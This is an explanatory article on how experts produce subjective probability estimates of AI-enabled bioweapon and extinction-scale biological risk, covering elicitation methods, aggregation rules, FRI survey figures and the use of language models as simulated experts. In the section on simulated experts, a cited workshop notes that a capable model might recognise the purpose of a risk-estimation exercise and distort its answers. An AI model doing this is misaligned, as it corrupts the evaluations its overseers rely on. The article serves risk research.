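# Subjective probability estimates of AI-enabled bioweapon risk and extinction-scale biological risk

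## What is being estimated, and what kind of number is it?

AI-enabled bioweapon risk is the possibility that someone uses artificial intelligence to make or release a pathogen or toxin that kills large numbers of people. Researchers have tried to estimate probabilities for events ranging from an outbreak in a given year that kills a hundred thousand people to human extinction caused by an engineered pathogen. Because nobody has observed such a catastrophe, research teams ask biologists, biosecurity specialists and generalist forecasters how likely they think it is, then combine their answers.

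*Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports a median expert estimate of 0.3% a year for the risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. The study comes from the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which surveys experts and people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments. FRI asked 46 experts about the year 2028, and half answered 0.3% or less while half answered 0.3% or more. The median is calculated from these answers, not from data on outbreaks, and it would have been the same if the most worried expert had answered 50% instead of 5%.

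The 0.3% figure covers accidents as well as attacks, since both are "human-caused". Specialists usually separate the two. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), for example, uses "biosecurity" for deliberate or unauthorised harm and "biosafety" for accidents in legitimate research. The figure also includes epidemics that don't involve AI. The abstract of the FRI study, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, gives 0.3% as a baseline, to which the experts then added the effect of various AI capabilities. An annual risk of 0.3% is about one in 333, or roughly 3% over a decade if the rate stays constant.

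### Degrees of belief and frequencies

Anyone can measure how often a die shows a four by throwing it six thousand times and counting the fours. The share will be close to one in six. An insurer does something similar when it divides last year's accidents by the number of drivers it covered and uses the result to set next year's premiums. Both numbers are relative frequencies, meaning the number of times something happened divided by the number of times it could have happened. Somebody still has to choose the group to count in, which statisticians call the reference class. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* gives the example of a man who wants to know his chance of living to 80. He is male, a non-smoker and a philosophy professor, and the share of people who reach 80 presumably differs between those groups.

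The difficulty is worse for an event that has never happened, because there is nothing yet to count. A coin tossed once has a frequency of heads of either 0 or 1, however fair it is, and a coin that is never tossed has no frequency. Philosophers call this the problem of the single case. Richard von Mises, who defended the frequency view, held that "probability of death" means nothing when it refers to one person. By that standard, a probability for a single year, such as 2028, is also meaningless.

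Counting the years without such an event doesn't solve this problem, because the result depends mostly on when the count starts. Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for such cases, gives an event that has not happened in N consecutive years a probability of 1/(N + 2) of happening in the next one. A forecaster who believes that no terrorist has caused an epidemic of this size in the past 80 years gets 1 in 82, or 1.2%. Starting the count in 2001 gives about 4%. To get 0.3%, the forecaster would need about 330 years without such an epidemic.

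The alternative is to treat the probability as a degree of belief. A subjective probability is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how strongly a person believes something will happen, and the classic way to define it is with a bet. Someone whose probability is 0.3% regards $3 as the fair price of a ticket that pays $1,000 if the epidemic happens, and would be equally willing to buy or sell the ticket at that price. This definition is harder to apply to extinction-scale events, because the winner might not survive to collect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a man in Britain who placed a bet during the solar eclipse of August 1999 that would have paid him a million pounds if the world ended. Philosophers therefore ask only which price a person regards as fair, whether or not any bet takes place.

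Degrees of belief still have to be consistent with one another. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a forecaster sees a 0.1% chance that an accident will cause next year's first large epidemic, a 0.25% chance that an attack will, and a 0.3% chance that one or the other will. An opponent could sell the forecaster a ticket that pays $1,000 for an accident at $1 and another for an attack at $2.50, then buy a ticket that pays $1,000 for either from the forecaster for $3. The payouts cancel, so the opponent keeps 50 cents whatever happens. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book, and forecasters can avoid one by obeying the ordinary laws of probability. But someone who says 0.0003% and someone who says 30% can both obey those laws, so the case for believing one over the other has to come from evidence or from a record of good forecasts on other questions. How far anyone can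 check estimates of biological risk is a harder question.

A subjective probability can also change when people learn something new, even if nothing else in the world has changed. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 after they saw the results of a laboratory trial. A degree of belief should respond to evidence in this way. A rate calculated from past outbreaks, as an insurer calculates an accident rate, would have stayed the same because the number of past outbreaks had not changed.

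In Scientific American's *Probability Probably Doesn’t Exist*, the statistician David Spiegelhalter warns that the words people ordinarily use to express uncertainty, such as "could", "might" or "is likely to", are treacherous. Two people who agree that an attack "could" happen may have 1 in 10 and 1 in 10,000 in mind. Spiegelhalter nonetheless regards probability in general as "a construction based on personal or collective judgements". Andrew Gelman, also a statistician, quotes the line in *Why probability probably doesn’t exist* (2025) and replies that one could say the same of almost any area of mathematics. Gelman thinks a mathematical model is useful because people can make decisions with it, and because they can compare its predictions with reality and improve it. People do have to make decisions about biological catastrophe, but they mostly can't check their estimates against reality.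 This difference, more than subjectivity, separates these estimates from a weather forecast.

### Four questions that run together

In public debate about AI and bioweapons, people tend to treat four questions as one: whether an AI system has a capability, whether a given actor can access it, whether anyone uses it successfully, and how many people then die.

Most of the published evidence concerns capability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a broad review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, cites a study in which OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology protocols. Company safety labels also concern capability. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that further testing would show the relevant capability, and OpenAI called its "High capability" designation of two systems precautionary.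 Such a label does not establish that an attack has become likely, which depends on three further questions.

Some developers of biological AI tools give access only to selected researchers, while others let anyone download theirs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites one survey that rated 23% of the highest-performing tools as having high misuse potential and found that 61.5% of those were fully open source, so about one in seven of the highest-performing tools was both. Nearly everyone can use the big chatbots, but their developers train them to refuse dangerous requests. These safeguards have improved but remain imperfect.

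Using a biological weapon successfully takes motive, materials, organisation and secrecy as well as knowledge. *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (Sandbrink, 2023) recounts that the Japanese doomsday cult Aum Shinrikyo failed in its biological programme even though its lead scientist was a virologist with a doctorate. The death toll of an attack can also vary widely. The cult's chemical attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed 14 people, but it could have killed hundreds and perhaps thousands if carried out as originally planned, according to *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, an article on the AI news site Transformer. The range is much wider for a contagious agent, because the toll then depends on whether the outbreak takes hold and how quickly governments respond.

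The four answers multiply, so strong evidence on one of them can still leave the overall risk very uncertain. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that the capability certainly exists, that a dangerous actor has a 50% chance of reaching it, that someone with access succeeds in a given year with probability 1%, and that one success in ten kills more than 100,000 people. The product is 0.05% a year. If the capability had only a 50% chance of existing, the product would be 0.025%. A test result that made the capability certain would therefore double the estimated risk but leave it small. An error of a factor of ten in the success rate would change the estimate tenfold, and no benchmark measures that rate.

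Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, treats getting from test results to risk as a research problem in its own right, and notes that data on terrorism is so scarce that much of the estimate has to rest on expert judgement. The sceptical paper *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) calls for both a sound account of how AI would raise the risk and a robust way to test it, and found the studies of the time immature and often speculative. Capability results have since become stronger, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* still names translating capabilities into risk estimates as the main gap in the evidence. According to Transformer, Anthropic has conceded that it is unsure how uplift in its evaluations carries over to the real world. Uplift is the gain in success that AI gives over other tools, such as an internet search.

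### Skilled attackers, unskilled attackers and the risk window

The risk depends as much on who gets AI help as on how good the help is. In 2023, Sandbrink distinguished between two types of software. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, could make existing capabilities available to more people. Biological design tools, which are trained on biological data and help to design proteins or other biological agents, could extend what sophisticated groups are able to do. Sandbrink expected the two to converge, and to some extent they have, because general-purpose AI agents can now operate specialised tools on a user's behalf. It is therefore clearer to classify the risk by user than by type of software.

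Skilled-actor assistance is AI help that lets trained biologists do what they could not do before, or do it faster. It increases what the most capable people can achieve. Low-skill end-to-end capability is AI help sufficient to take a person without specialist training through every stage of making a weapon, which increases the number of people who can make one at all. This is a demanding standard because a novice who gets superb advice on nine of ten steps but fails at the tenth has no weapon, whereas a trained biologist may have needed help with only one step. Part of the difficulty is tacit knowledge, practical know-how that is rarely written down. Sandbrink thought that AI could supply the unwritten tweaks to a procedure that an expert could explain if asked, but could do little about the muscle memory needed for laboratory work until robots do that work.

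Experts disagree about which case deserves more worry. Most of the biosecurity experts whom Transformer interviewed feared sophisticated actors more than novices, reasoning that a disgruntled virology postdoc with AI is more likely to succeed than a random untrained person. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has warned of both. He argues that if enough malicious but otherwise average people gain an easy way to kill millions, one of them will eventually use it. These positions are compatible because a single novice can be far less dangerous than a single postdoc while novices as a group are more dangerous, provided that AI helps with the whole process.

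A risk window is a period in which a class of actor could use AI to make a biological weapon and defences have not caught up. It opens when that class has both capability and access, so skilled and unskilled attackers may have windows with different dates. It closes when defences such as AI safeguards, screening of synthetic DNA orders, disease surveillance and vaccines bring the risk back down. The total risk depends on the window's length as much as on the yearly risk. A risk of 1% a year adds up to about 3% over three years and about 18% over twenty. Writers also use "window" in a nearly opposite sense. Guerra (2026), in *Newly created viruses are a warning*, argues that "we still have a window" to stop AI-enabled bioweapons, meaning the time left to build layered defences before the capability is beyond dispute.

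### The scale of harm, and why the record is so thin

Estimates of biological risk cluster around four levels of harm: 10,000 deaths, 100,000 deaths, the death of a large share of humanity, and extinction. The second level is ten times the first, but even a tenth of humanity is about 8,000 times the second. Each level also includes all higher death tolls. An epidemic with "more than 100,000 deaths" might kill 150,000 people or everyone, so the 0.3% includes whatever probability the experts gave to extinction but doesn't show what that probability was. Forecasters have to estimate extinction risk separately, as they did in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which FRI ran in 2022. Williams's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports the tournament's forecasts for catastrophe and extinction side by side.

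Known deliberate attacks have killed far fewer people than even the lowest level, 10,000 deaths. The anthrax letters of 2001, the deadliest biological attack in modern American history, killed five people. Steph Batalis of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Transformer that there have been fewer than a couple of dozen bioattacks in history. Deaths from older attacks are hard to count. In 1763 the British commander Jeffery Amherst urged the use of smallpox-infected blankets against Native Americans, and no one can now separate any deaths he caused from those of outbreaks already under way. Some governments had biological weapons but held back from using them. Sandbrink notes that the United States kept its biological weapons of the 1960s out of its war plans because they had a short shelf life and could endanger its own troops. Iraq, also according to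 Sandbrink, never used its stock, probably because it doubted the weapons would work and feared retaliation.

The usual explanation for why individuals and small groups have rarely carried out biological attacks is that few people have both the skill and the motive. The United States alone produces nearly 10,000 doctorates in the biological and biomedical sciences every year, but almost none of the recipients want to kill strangers, and the few people who do mostly lack the training. The short record of attacks doesn't show whether skill or motive has been the main constraint. AI that supplies the skill could raise the risk a great deal if lack of skill has been holding back people who would otherwise attack, but even excellent AI help would change little if hardly anyone wants to use a pathogen. Batalis also notes that with so few cases, it is hard to say whether knowledge is the barrier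 at all.

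## How is expert judgement turned into a probability?

How researchers ask people for a probability affects the answers they give. People who have just heard a number tend to give an answer close to it, which psychologists call anchoring. They think an event is more likely when an example comes easily to mind, and in meetings they defer to whoever is most senior or sounds most certain. Structured elicitation is a fixed procedure for getting probabilities from people and combining them, designed to reduce these biases.

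Overconfidence is the hardest of these biases to remove. In *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making for public policy* (2014), M. Granger Morgan, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, summarises 21 studies in which people gave ranges that they were 98% sure contained the answer to a factual question. The answer should have fallen outside the range 2% of the time, but in most of the studies it fell outside far more often. Morgan recommends asking for the highest and lowest plausible values before the best guess, and then asking how the truth could lie outside that range. He also warns against using elicitation, which can only summarise existing evidence, as a cheap replacement for research.

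### Delphi and IDEA

The Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, is mainly meant to keep experts from deferring to one another. Each expert reads the same briefing and privately sends a facilitator an estimate with written reasons. The facilitator circulates an anonymous summary of where the group agrees, where it disagrees and what the outliers argue. The experts then revise their estimates, and the rounds continue until the estimates stop changing much. Because the experts don't know who said what, a junior analyst's argument can count for as much as a professor's.

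In an early Delphi experiment reported by Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer in 1963, seven experts estimated how many atomic bombs a Soviet planner would need to cut American munitions output by a set amount. The highest estimate was a hundred times the lowest in the first round and about twice the lowest in the last. That proves little about accuracy, since a group can converge on a wrong number. Better evidence comes from Gene Rowe and George Wright's 1999 review of studies comparing Delphi with other methods. Delphi groups did better than the average of estimates from people who had not interacted in twelve studies, worse in two and equally well in two. They did better than ordinary meetings in five studies, worse in one and equally well in two. Rowe and Wright found no consistent advantage over other structured procedures. Many of the studies tested students on general knowledge.

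Delphi is also slow. Lorenz and Fritz (2026) estimate in *Scalable Delphi* that a typical three-round study takes three to four months, and that experts may each charge several hundred dollars an hour. An American assessment of severe accidents at five nuclear plants, published in 1990, involved several hundred experts and took several years.

The IDEA protocol is a modified Delphi whose name stands for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. Experts first make their own estimates, then see and discuss one another's answers, and then give a second estimate in private. The organisers combine the second estimates mathematically. The discussion is for sharing evidence and clearing up ambiguous wording, and the experts don't have to agree. For each quantity, an expert gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess and a percentage for how sure they are that the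 truth lies between the two limits. Asking for the percentage is meant to reduce overconfidence. Andrew Speirs-Bridge and colleagues found in 2010 that experts who chose their own confidence level were less overconfident than experts told to give, say, an 80% range. Anca Hanea and colleagues reported in 2016 that answers became more accurate after the discussion.

Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) tried the protocol on a question about AI and computer crime in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*. Most of the team work at SaferAI, a nonprofit that develops methods for managing AI risk. They told cybersecurity experts that a criminal group has a 25% chance of creating a piece of malware without AI, then asked how that chance would change if the group had a language model that could solve a particular puzzle from Cybench, a set of 40 hacking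 problems, but nothing harder. The experts considered five puzzles, which the fastest human teams had solved in anywhere from 7 minutes to five and a half hours. For each puzzle, the experts had seven and a half minutes to read and estimate, five to discuss and two and a half to revise. Their combined estimate was 30–35% for the language models of the time and 40–65% for a model that could solve the hardest puzzles.

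The two-hour pilot also showed how eliciting estimates can go wrong. Seven experts answered every question, and the organisers removed answers from two experts who had misread what was being asked. One participant put the chance at 75% for the easiest puzzle, then lowered it to 30% after a discussion with two colleagues who had both said about 25%. The numbers don't show whether that participant corrected a mistake or gave in to the majority.

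The experts worked in two groups, whose estimates came to differ by an average of 16.6 percentage points, according to Lorenz and Fritz. One group reasoned that many criminals have little technical skill, so a model that solved hard puzzles would help them a great deal. The other thought that solving isolated puzzles is weak evidence of a model's ability to help with the messy work of building real malware. After discussion, the panel held closer to two opinions than to seven. A biosecurity panel faces the same problem when its members must infer the risk of an attack from a model's score on a virology test.

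### Cooke's classical model

Delphi and IDEA usually weight experts equally. In his 1991 book *Experts in Uncertainty*, the mathematician Roger Cooke set out a "classical model" that weights experts by how well they answer questions with known answers. This is meant to reduce overconfidence and the influence of reputation.

For every quantity, each expert gives three numbers, which they think the true value has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. Some quantities are "seed" questions, whose answers the analyst knows and the expert doesn't. The three numbers divide the possible values into four bins, and if the expert is well calibrated, the true answers should land in those bins 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. Cooke measures the gap between these expected shares p and the observed shares s with the formula I = Σ s × ln(s/p). He then multiplies I by twice the number of seed questions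 and compares the result with a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance.

A second score, the information score, measures how concentrated an expert's distribution is compared with a flat one that covers the whole range of the panel's answers. Without it, an expert could do well by giving very wide ranges. The expert's weight is the calibration score multiplied by the information score, or zero if the calibration score is below a cut-off.

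Suppose, with invented numbers, that two experts answer 20 seed questions. For the first expert, the true answers fall into the four bins 2, 8, 8 and 2 times, so four lie outside the 90% range, where two would be expected. The formula gives I = 0.044 and a calibration score of about 0.62. For the second expert, the true answers fall into the bins 5, 5, 5 and 5 times, so ten lie outside the range, and the calibration score is about 0.00014. Even if the second expert's answers carry three times as much information, their weight is less than a thousandth of the first expert's. Because calibration and information are multiplied, precise answers can almost never make up for bad calibration.

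Researchers disagree about whether the weights improve predictions. A fair test has to score the weighted panel on seed questions that were not used to set the weights. Robert Clemen ran such a test in 2008 and found no clear advantage over equal weights. Abigail Colson and Cooke repeated the test in 2017 on 33 newer studies and found that performance weights did better in most of them. The choice sometimes makes little difference. In a 2019 study of sea-level rise from melting ice sheets, for example, the two kinds of weighting gave similar medians for 2050 under high warming.

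Good seed questions are hard to find for biological catastrophe. An analyst can easily test virologists on virology, or epidemiologists on the size of past outbreaks, but good answers may reveal little about how well they judge terrorists' intentions or what an untrained person could do with a chatbot. The method assumes that experts who are well calibrated on the seed questions will also be well calibrated on the target question, and nobody can check that assumption for an event that has never happened.

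### Tournaments, and questions that never resolve

A forecasting tournament doesn't need seed questions because it scores people on the real ones. The best-known example is the Good Judgment Project, which competed from 2011 in tournaments funded by the research arm of the American intelligence services. Thousands of volunteers gave probabilities for political and economic questions that would be settled within months. The organisers used the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 80% for an event that happens scores 0.04, and lower scores are better. Forecasters can expect the best score when they report the probability they believe, without exaggerating or hedging.

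Forecasting tournaments are meant to counter overconfidence and vagueness by giving people regular feedback. In one tournament, the organisers randomly assigned volunteers to different conditions, which makes the evidence unusually good. Less than an hour of training in probability improved Brier scores by 6–11% over a control group, and people working in teams did better than those working alone. The organisers called the top 2% superforecasters, and most of that group's advantage lasted into later years. These results don't show that the same people forecast well on events decades away, and very rare events may not occur often enough, even in a long tournament, to distinguish good forecasters from bad ones.

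In 2021, Ezra Karger and colleagues proposed reciprocal scoring, also called intersubjective scoring, to reward careful forecasting on questions that won't resolve in time to score the answers. Organisers form two separate groups of capable forecasters and pay each group's members for predicting the other group's median answer. A forecaster who expects the other group to try hard to find the truth should do the same, because the truth is the one thing both groups have in common. In an experiment on questions with known answers, people rewarded this way were about as accurate as people rewarded for being right. FRI used a version of the method for the long-range questions in the XPT.

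The method can encourage effort, but it also pays people to agree. A biologist who has good private reasons to put a risk at 5%, but expects the other group to say 0.3%, earns more by answering 0.3%. The method also can't detect an error that everyone shares. If both groups start from the same mistaken figure in a famous report, both can repeat it and collect the reward.

The procedures described so far all start from a question somebody has already written, so they leave out catastrophes nobody has thought of. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes that one team write detailed catastrophe scenarios and a separate team of insurance underwriters estimate their probability and cost. American insurers already estimate their losses from hypothetical terrorist attacks under a federal programme, including a radioactive car bomb at a named street corner in Atlanta. Separating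 the teams is sensible because a vivid story can make an event feel more likely, even though every added detail makes it less likely. However, the case for the proposal rests on a mathematical model, not a trial with real underwriters.

### Five answers and three results

Once the experts have answered, an analyst has to combine their answers. Suppose five experts put the yearly chance of an epidemic at 0.01%, 0.1%, 0.3%, 1% and 10%. The median, or middle answer, is 0.3%. The arithmetic mean, which is the sum divided by five, is about 2.3%. To find the geometric mean of odds, the analyst first converts each probability to odds by dividing it by the chance that the event doesn't happen, so 10% becomes 1 to 9. The analyst then multiplies the five odds together, takes the fifth root and converts the result back to a probability, which is about 0.32%.

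The same five people, with the same beliefs, have therefore produced estimates that differ by a factor of seven. The table shows how each result changes when one expert takes a more extreme view.

| Rule | Original five answers | Highest answer is 50%, not 10% | Lowest answer is 0.0001%, not 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.32% | 0.49% | 0.13% |
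| Arithmetic mean | 2.28% | 10.3% | 2.28% |

The median works well when a panel's extreme answers probably come from mistakes, such as a misread question or a misplaced decimal point. But it also discards an extreme answer from the one person who knows something important.

The arithmetic mean is the right answer for a decision-maker who thinks that one of the five experts is correct but has no idea which. That decision-maker sees a one in five chance that the true figure is 10%, which contributes two percentage points to the mean. The other four experts together add less than 0.3 points. If the lowest estimate fell from 0.01% to 0.0001%, the mean would barely change, because both figures are almost zero compared with 10%.

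The geometric mean of odds measures disagreement by ratios, so a move from 0.1% to 1% counts for about as much as a move from 1% to 10%. This makes sense if experts reach their answers by multiplying, as they do when they combine independent pieces of evidence. If all five experts learn something that doubles their odds, the combined odds double too, so the analyst gets the same result by combining the answers before or after the news. The method's drawback is that one answer of zero makes the combined answer zero.

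The three rules give similar results when the answers are close together. For answers of 20%, 25%, 30%, 35% and 40%, the median and the mean are both 30% and the geometric mean of odds is 29.5%. The biological answers produce a sevenfold gap because they span a factor of a thousand and most are close to zero, so high answers can raise the mean far more than low ones can lower it.

Evidence from tournaments doesn't settle the choice. Ville Satopää and colleagues found in 2014 that averaging forecasts on the log-odds scale, which is equivalent to taking the geometric mean of odds, worked well on geopolitical questions. It worked better when they moved the result further from 50%, on the theory that each forecaster holds only part of the relevant information. But those questions were mostly about events with a substantial chance of happening. Multiplying the log-odds by 1.5 would reduce the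 0.32% from the five answers above to about 0.02%, a seventeenfold cut that no data on biological attacks could justify.

The arithmetic mean is the most defensible choice for deciding how much to spend on prevention, because expected deaths depend on it. An epidemic that kills at least 100,000 people implies at least 300 expected deaths a year at 0.3% and about 2,300 at 2.3%. The median is better for describing what a typical expert thinks. The 0.3% a year in FRI's survey is a median, so a reader can't infer from it whether the mean was 0.4% or 4%. Morgan doubts that analysts should combine estimates at all when experts disagree about how the world works. He suggests running the analysis separately with each expert's view to see whether the decision changes. The decision might well change across the five answers above, and a single pooled number would hide that.

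### How AI risk modelling uses these methods

SaferAI has since expanded its pilot into a full procedure, described in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025). The procedure breaks a type of attack into quantities such as the number of attackers, the number of attempts, the chance of success at each step and the damage. A panel then estimates each quantity under the IDEA protocol, usually for about five levels of AI capability. The experts do calibration exercises first, and superforecasters question their reasoning during the discussion. A risk model can take up to a month of part-time work from people who know both AI and the relevant field, so the team also uses language models as estimators.

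The organisers fit a probability curve to each expert's best guess and range for each quantity, then combine the answers by Monte Carlo simulation. In each of many rounds, a computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for each quantity from that expert's curves and calculates the resulting risk. It records the spread of results across all rounds. Because each expert is equally likely to be picked, the average of these results is an arithmetic mean of the experts' results, so one expert with a very high estimate can raise it a lot.

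Using one expert's estimates for a whole round matters because people who are optimistic about one step tend to be optimistic about the others. Suppose an attack has two steps. One expert gives each step a 10% chance and another gives each 50%. Their overall estimates are 1% and 25%, which average 13%. Averaging the two experts' estimates for each step first would instead give 30% per step and 9% overall.

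Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their three-number estimates describe uncertainty about an average and leave out the full variety of possible attacks. They expect this to understate total risk when the distribution has a fat tail, meaning that very large events are rare but frequent enough to dominate the average. They recommend modelling such risks separately. This is a serious limitation for biology, where much of the concern is about the worst cases. So far they have tested the method in depth only on cyberattacks.

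*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) tries to apply the approach to biology and concludes that it would have to rely much more on elicitation there. A panel on cyberattacks can consult databases of software flaws, reports of breaches and simulated networks on which researchers test AI systems. If the panel gets the number of attacks or their success rate wrong, later data can correct it. Biology has no comparable record of attempts, success rates or casualties. The paper calls the resulting numbers "structured expert priors rather than empirical posteriors", meaning estimates that have not yet been updated with data on outcomes. It recommends that panels include specialists in biological weapons and biodefence as well as biosecurity. It also reports finding no published biological study that elicits a probability for every stage of an attack against an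 explicit baseline and that several AI companies accept.

Murray and colleagues point out that the lack of attacks sets an upper limit on the risk. That limit is loose. If no attack has caused a large epidemic in 80 years, a constant yearly risk of up to about 3.7% is still compatible with that record at the 95% confidence level. The record therefore can't be used to decide between the 0.3% and the 2.3% that came from the same five answers. It also covers a period when attackers didn't have capable AI.

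*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) drew on a workshop of 22 experts and reached a conclusion close to Morgan's warning. It describes the growing use of elicitation as partly a way to make up for tests of AI systems that don't measure what a risk model needs. Better elicitation would improve the estimates, but a more realistic test might improve them more.

### Can language models stand in for experts?

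A simulated expert is a language model that an analyst instructs to answer as, for instance, a malware specialist with ten years' experience. Simulated experts are appealing because people who understand both AI and biological weapons are scarce and expensive, while a simulated panel can answer hundreds of questions in an afternoon and answer them again when the evidence changes.

Lorenz and Fritz make the most thorough case in favour. They took published results on how often AI agents succeed at hacking tasks, hid one agent's score and asked a panel of five simulated experts to estimate it from the others. Panels running on GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, both since superseded, were wrong by about 5 percentage points on average. Guessing the average of the other agents' scores gave errors of 12 to 20 points. The panels became much less accurate when the names of the agents and benchmarks were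 removed, which suggests they had been using relevant knowledge as well as patterns in the numbers. Lorenz and Fritz also repeated SaferAI's malware pilot. The GPT-5.1 panel came within 5 points of one of the two human groups, much closer than the human groups were to each other.

Simulated panels can also expose a badly worded question. In a study of ransomware, most of the simulated experts gave strangely low estimates of the size of a ransom payment. Their written reasoning showed that they had started from the product of two figures in the briefing, a 30% chance that a victim pays and an average payment of $550,000, although the question was only about the payment. After the researchers clarified the wording, GPT-5.1's estimates came within 6% of the human median. Reconvening a human panel to fix such a problem could take months.

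The uncertainty that simulated panels report is much less reliable. In the tests with hidden scores, the simulated experts' plausible ranges contained the true value only 39–80% of the time, depending on the benchmark. Different personas on the same model also give similar answers. In the ransomware study, their answers differed by an average of 2.4 percentage points in the first round and 0.5 after they had seen the group's feedback. The same persona on two different models differed by 4.8 points, and feedback barely reduced that gap. Five personas on one model are therefore more like one expert asked five times than a panel, and an analyst who treats their agreement as confidence will be misled.

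Other comparisons are less favourable. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), a companion to SaferAI's method, reports that simulated experts tended to agree with the more conservative humans, so their estimates of total risk may be too low. They also sometimes judged, implausibly, that a more capable model would help attackers less. *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026) describes a security survey in which different models rarely gave similar answers, even with identical personas and instructions. Their answers also had little in common with those of six human experts, but the humans disagreed widely too, so matching them would have been a poor test of accuracy. Simulated experts may do well when given a detailed briefing and a numerical question close to known data, and badly without them, which would help reconcile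 these results with the more favourable ones.

Few questions in biology are of that kind. Lorenz and Fritz found that simulated and human panels diverged most on distant forecasts and on open-ended counts, such as the number of attackers. In their repeat of the ice-sheet study, the simulated panels' medians for 2050 under high warming were about half the human figure. None of these comparisons tested a forecast of AI-enabled biological attacks, which depends on an open-ended count of this sort.

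Jackson and colleagues add that using language models to estimate how dangerous language models are would be circular even if the models were more accurate, and that a more capable model might recognise the purpose of the exercise and distort its answers. Policymakers may also refuse to act on a number that no accountable person will defend. The workshop participants still wanted to see the idea tested, largely because human experts are hard to find. For biological risk, the best-supported use of simulated experts at present is in preparing a human panel, where they can find ambiguous questions and show which evidence changes the answer. Counting them as extra panel members would make the panel look larger without adding much independent judgement.

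## How likely do experts think a human-caused epidemic is, and how much would AI raise the risk?

The median estimate of 0.3% a year comes from *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, a survey published in July 2025 by Bridget Williams, Luca Righetti and eleven colleagues. According to TIME, they questioned 46 experts and 22 superforecasters between December 2024 and February 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute calls it the largest survey ever of expert views on how language models might enable the use of bioweapons.

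The experts included faculty from top-ranked molecular biology laboratories, members of the Engineering Biology Research Consortium, people who had attended major workshops on AI and biosecurity, and researchers at biosecurity think tanks. Of the 46 experts, 27 reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, 11 in biosecurity alone and 8 in laboratory biology alone. Most had a doctorate. People who go to workshops on AI and biosecurity probably worry about the subject more than the average biologist does, so the median depends partly on how many of them FRI recruited.

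All participants first estimated the 2028 risk of a human-caused epidemic, accidental or deliberate, with more than 100,000 deaths. They then estimated it again for each of thirteen hypothetical capabilities, assuming that language models had reached a stated level of performance in the first three months of 2026. That leaves almost two years in which attackers could start using the new capability and governments could respond.

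### The answers and their spread

One of the thirteen assumptions was that a language model had matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which covers troubleshooting laboratory experiments. On that assumption, the median expert's estimate rose from 0.3% to 1.5%. Some of the other assumed capabilities raised it by about as much. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* describes the superforecasters' results as similar.

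FRI's chart of these results shows a 95% confidence interval around each median. The interval shows how far the median might have moved if FRI had recruited a different 46 people of the same kind, not the range of expert opinion. With 46 answers, such an interval runs roughly from the 16th lowest answer to the 31st, so about a third of the experts gave answers below it and about a third gave answers above it.

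Individual experts' estimates differ by far more than the fivefold rise. A later FRI survey also produced a median of 0.3%, but the middle half of its answers ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a two-hundredfold difference. At least a quarter of that panel gave 1% or more without assuming any new AI capability.

The experts also considered a future in which AI had enabled half of non-experts to synthesise living influenza virus. Their median estimate for that case was 1.25%, slightly lower than the 1.5% for the virology test, although the influenza scenario seems to warrant the higher estimate. A model that answers troubleshooting questions may or may not be of practical help to a novice, whereas in the influenza scenario AI has already helped a very large number of novices succeed. The experts may have reasoned that an ordinary influenza virus is unlikely to kill 100,000 people, or that a high VCT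 score implies skill with many other viruses. The difference could also be chance, since the panel was so small. But even equal estimates would be surprising for such different capabilities, so the experts may have been answering a vaguer question, such as how worried they would be if AI turned out to be very good at biology.

### What a conditional forecast means

The 1.5% is a conditional forecast, a probability given on the assumption that some stated thing has happened. The 0.3% is unconditional. It is often read as the risk without AI, or the risk if AI does badly on the test, but it is neither. It is an average over all the ways the future might go, including those in which AI passes:

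P(epidemic) = P(pass) × P(epidemic | pass) + P(fail) × P(epidemic | fail)

The vertical bar means "given". Suppose one expert gives the median answers and sees a 10% chance that AI will pass by early 2026. A pass contributes 10% × 1.5%, or 0.15 percentage points, to the overall risk. The other 0.15 points must come from the 90% chance of a fail, which makes the risk in that case about 0.17%. This expert therefore thinks an epidemic is nine times as likely after a pass as after a fail, although the published figures differ by a factor of five.

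The formula also means that an expert who answers 0.3% and 1.5% can't consistently think a pass is more than 20% likely, because the first term alone would then exceed 0.3%. This limit doesn't have to hold exactly for group medians, since the median answers to the two questions may come from different people.

The fivefold and ninefold differences don't measure how much risk AI would cause. An expert who learns that a model has passed a hard test sooner than expected also learns that AI in general is improving quickly, and perhaps that nobody has slowed it down. Much of the extra risk may come from these broader conditions.

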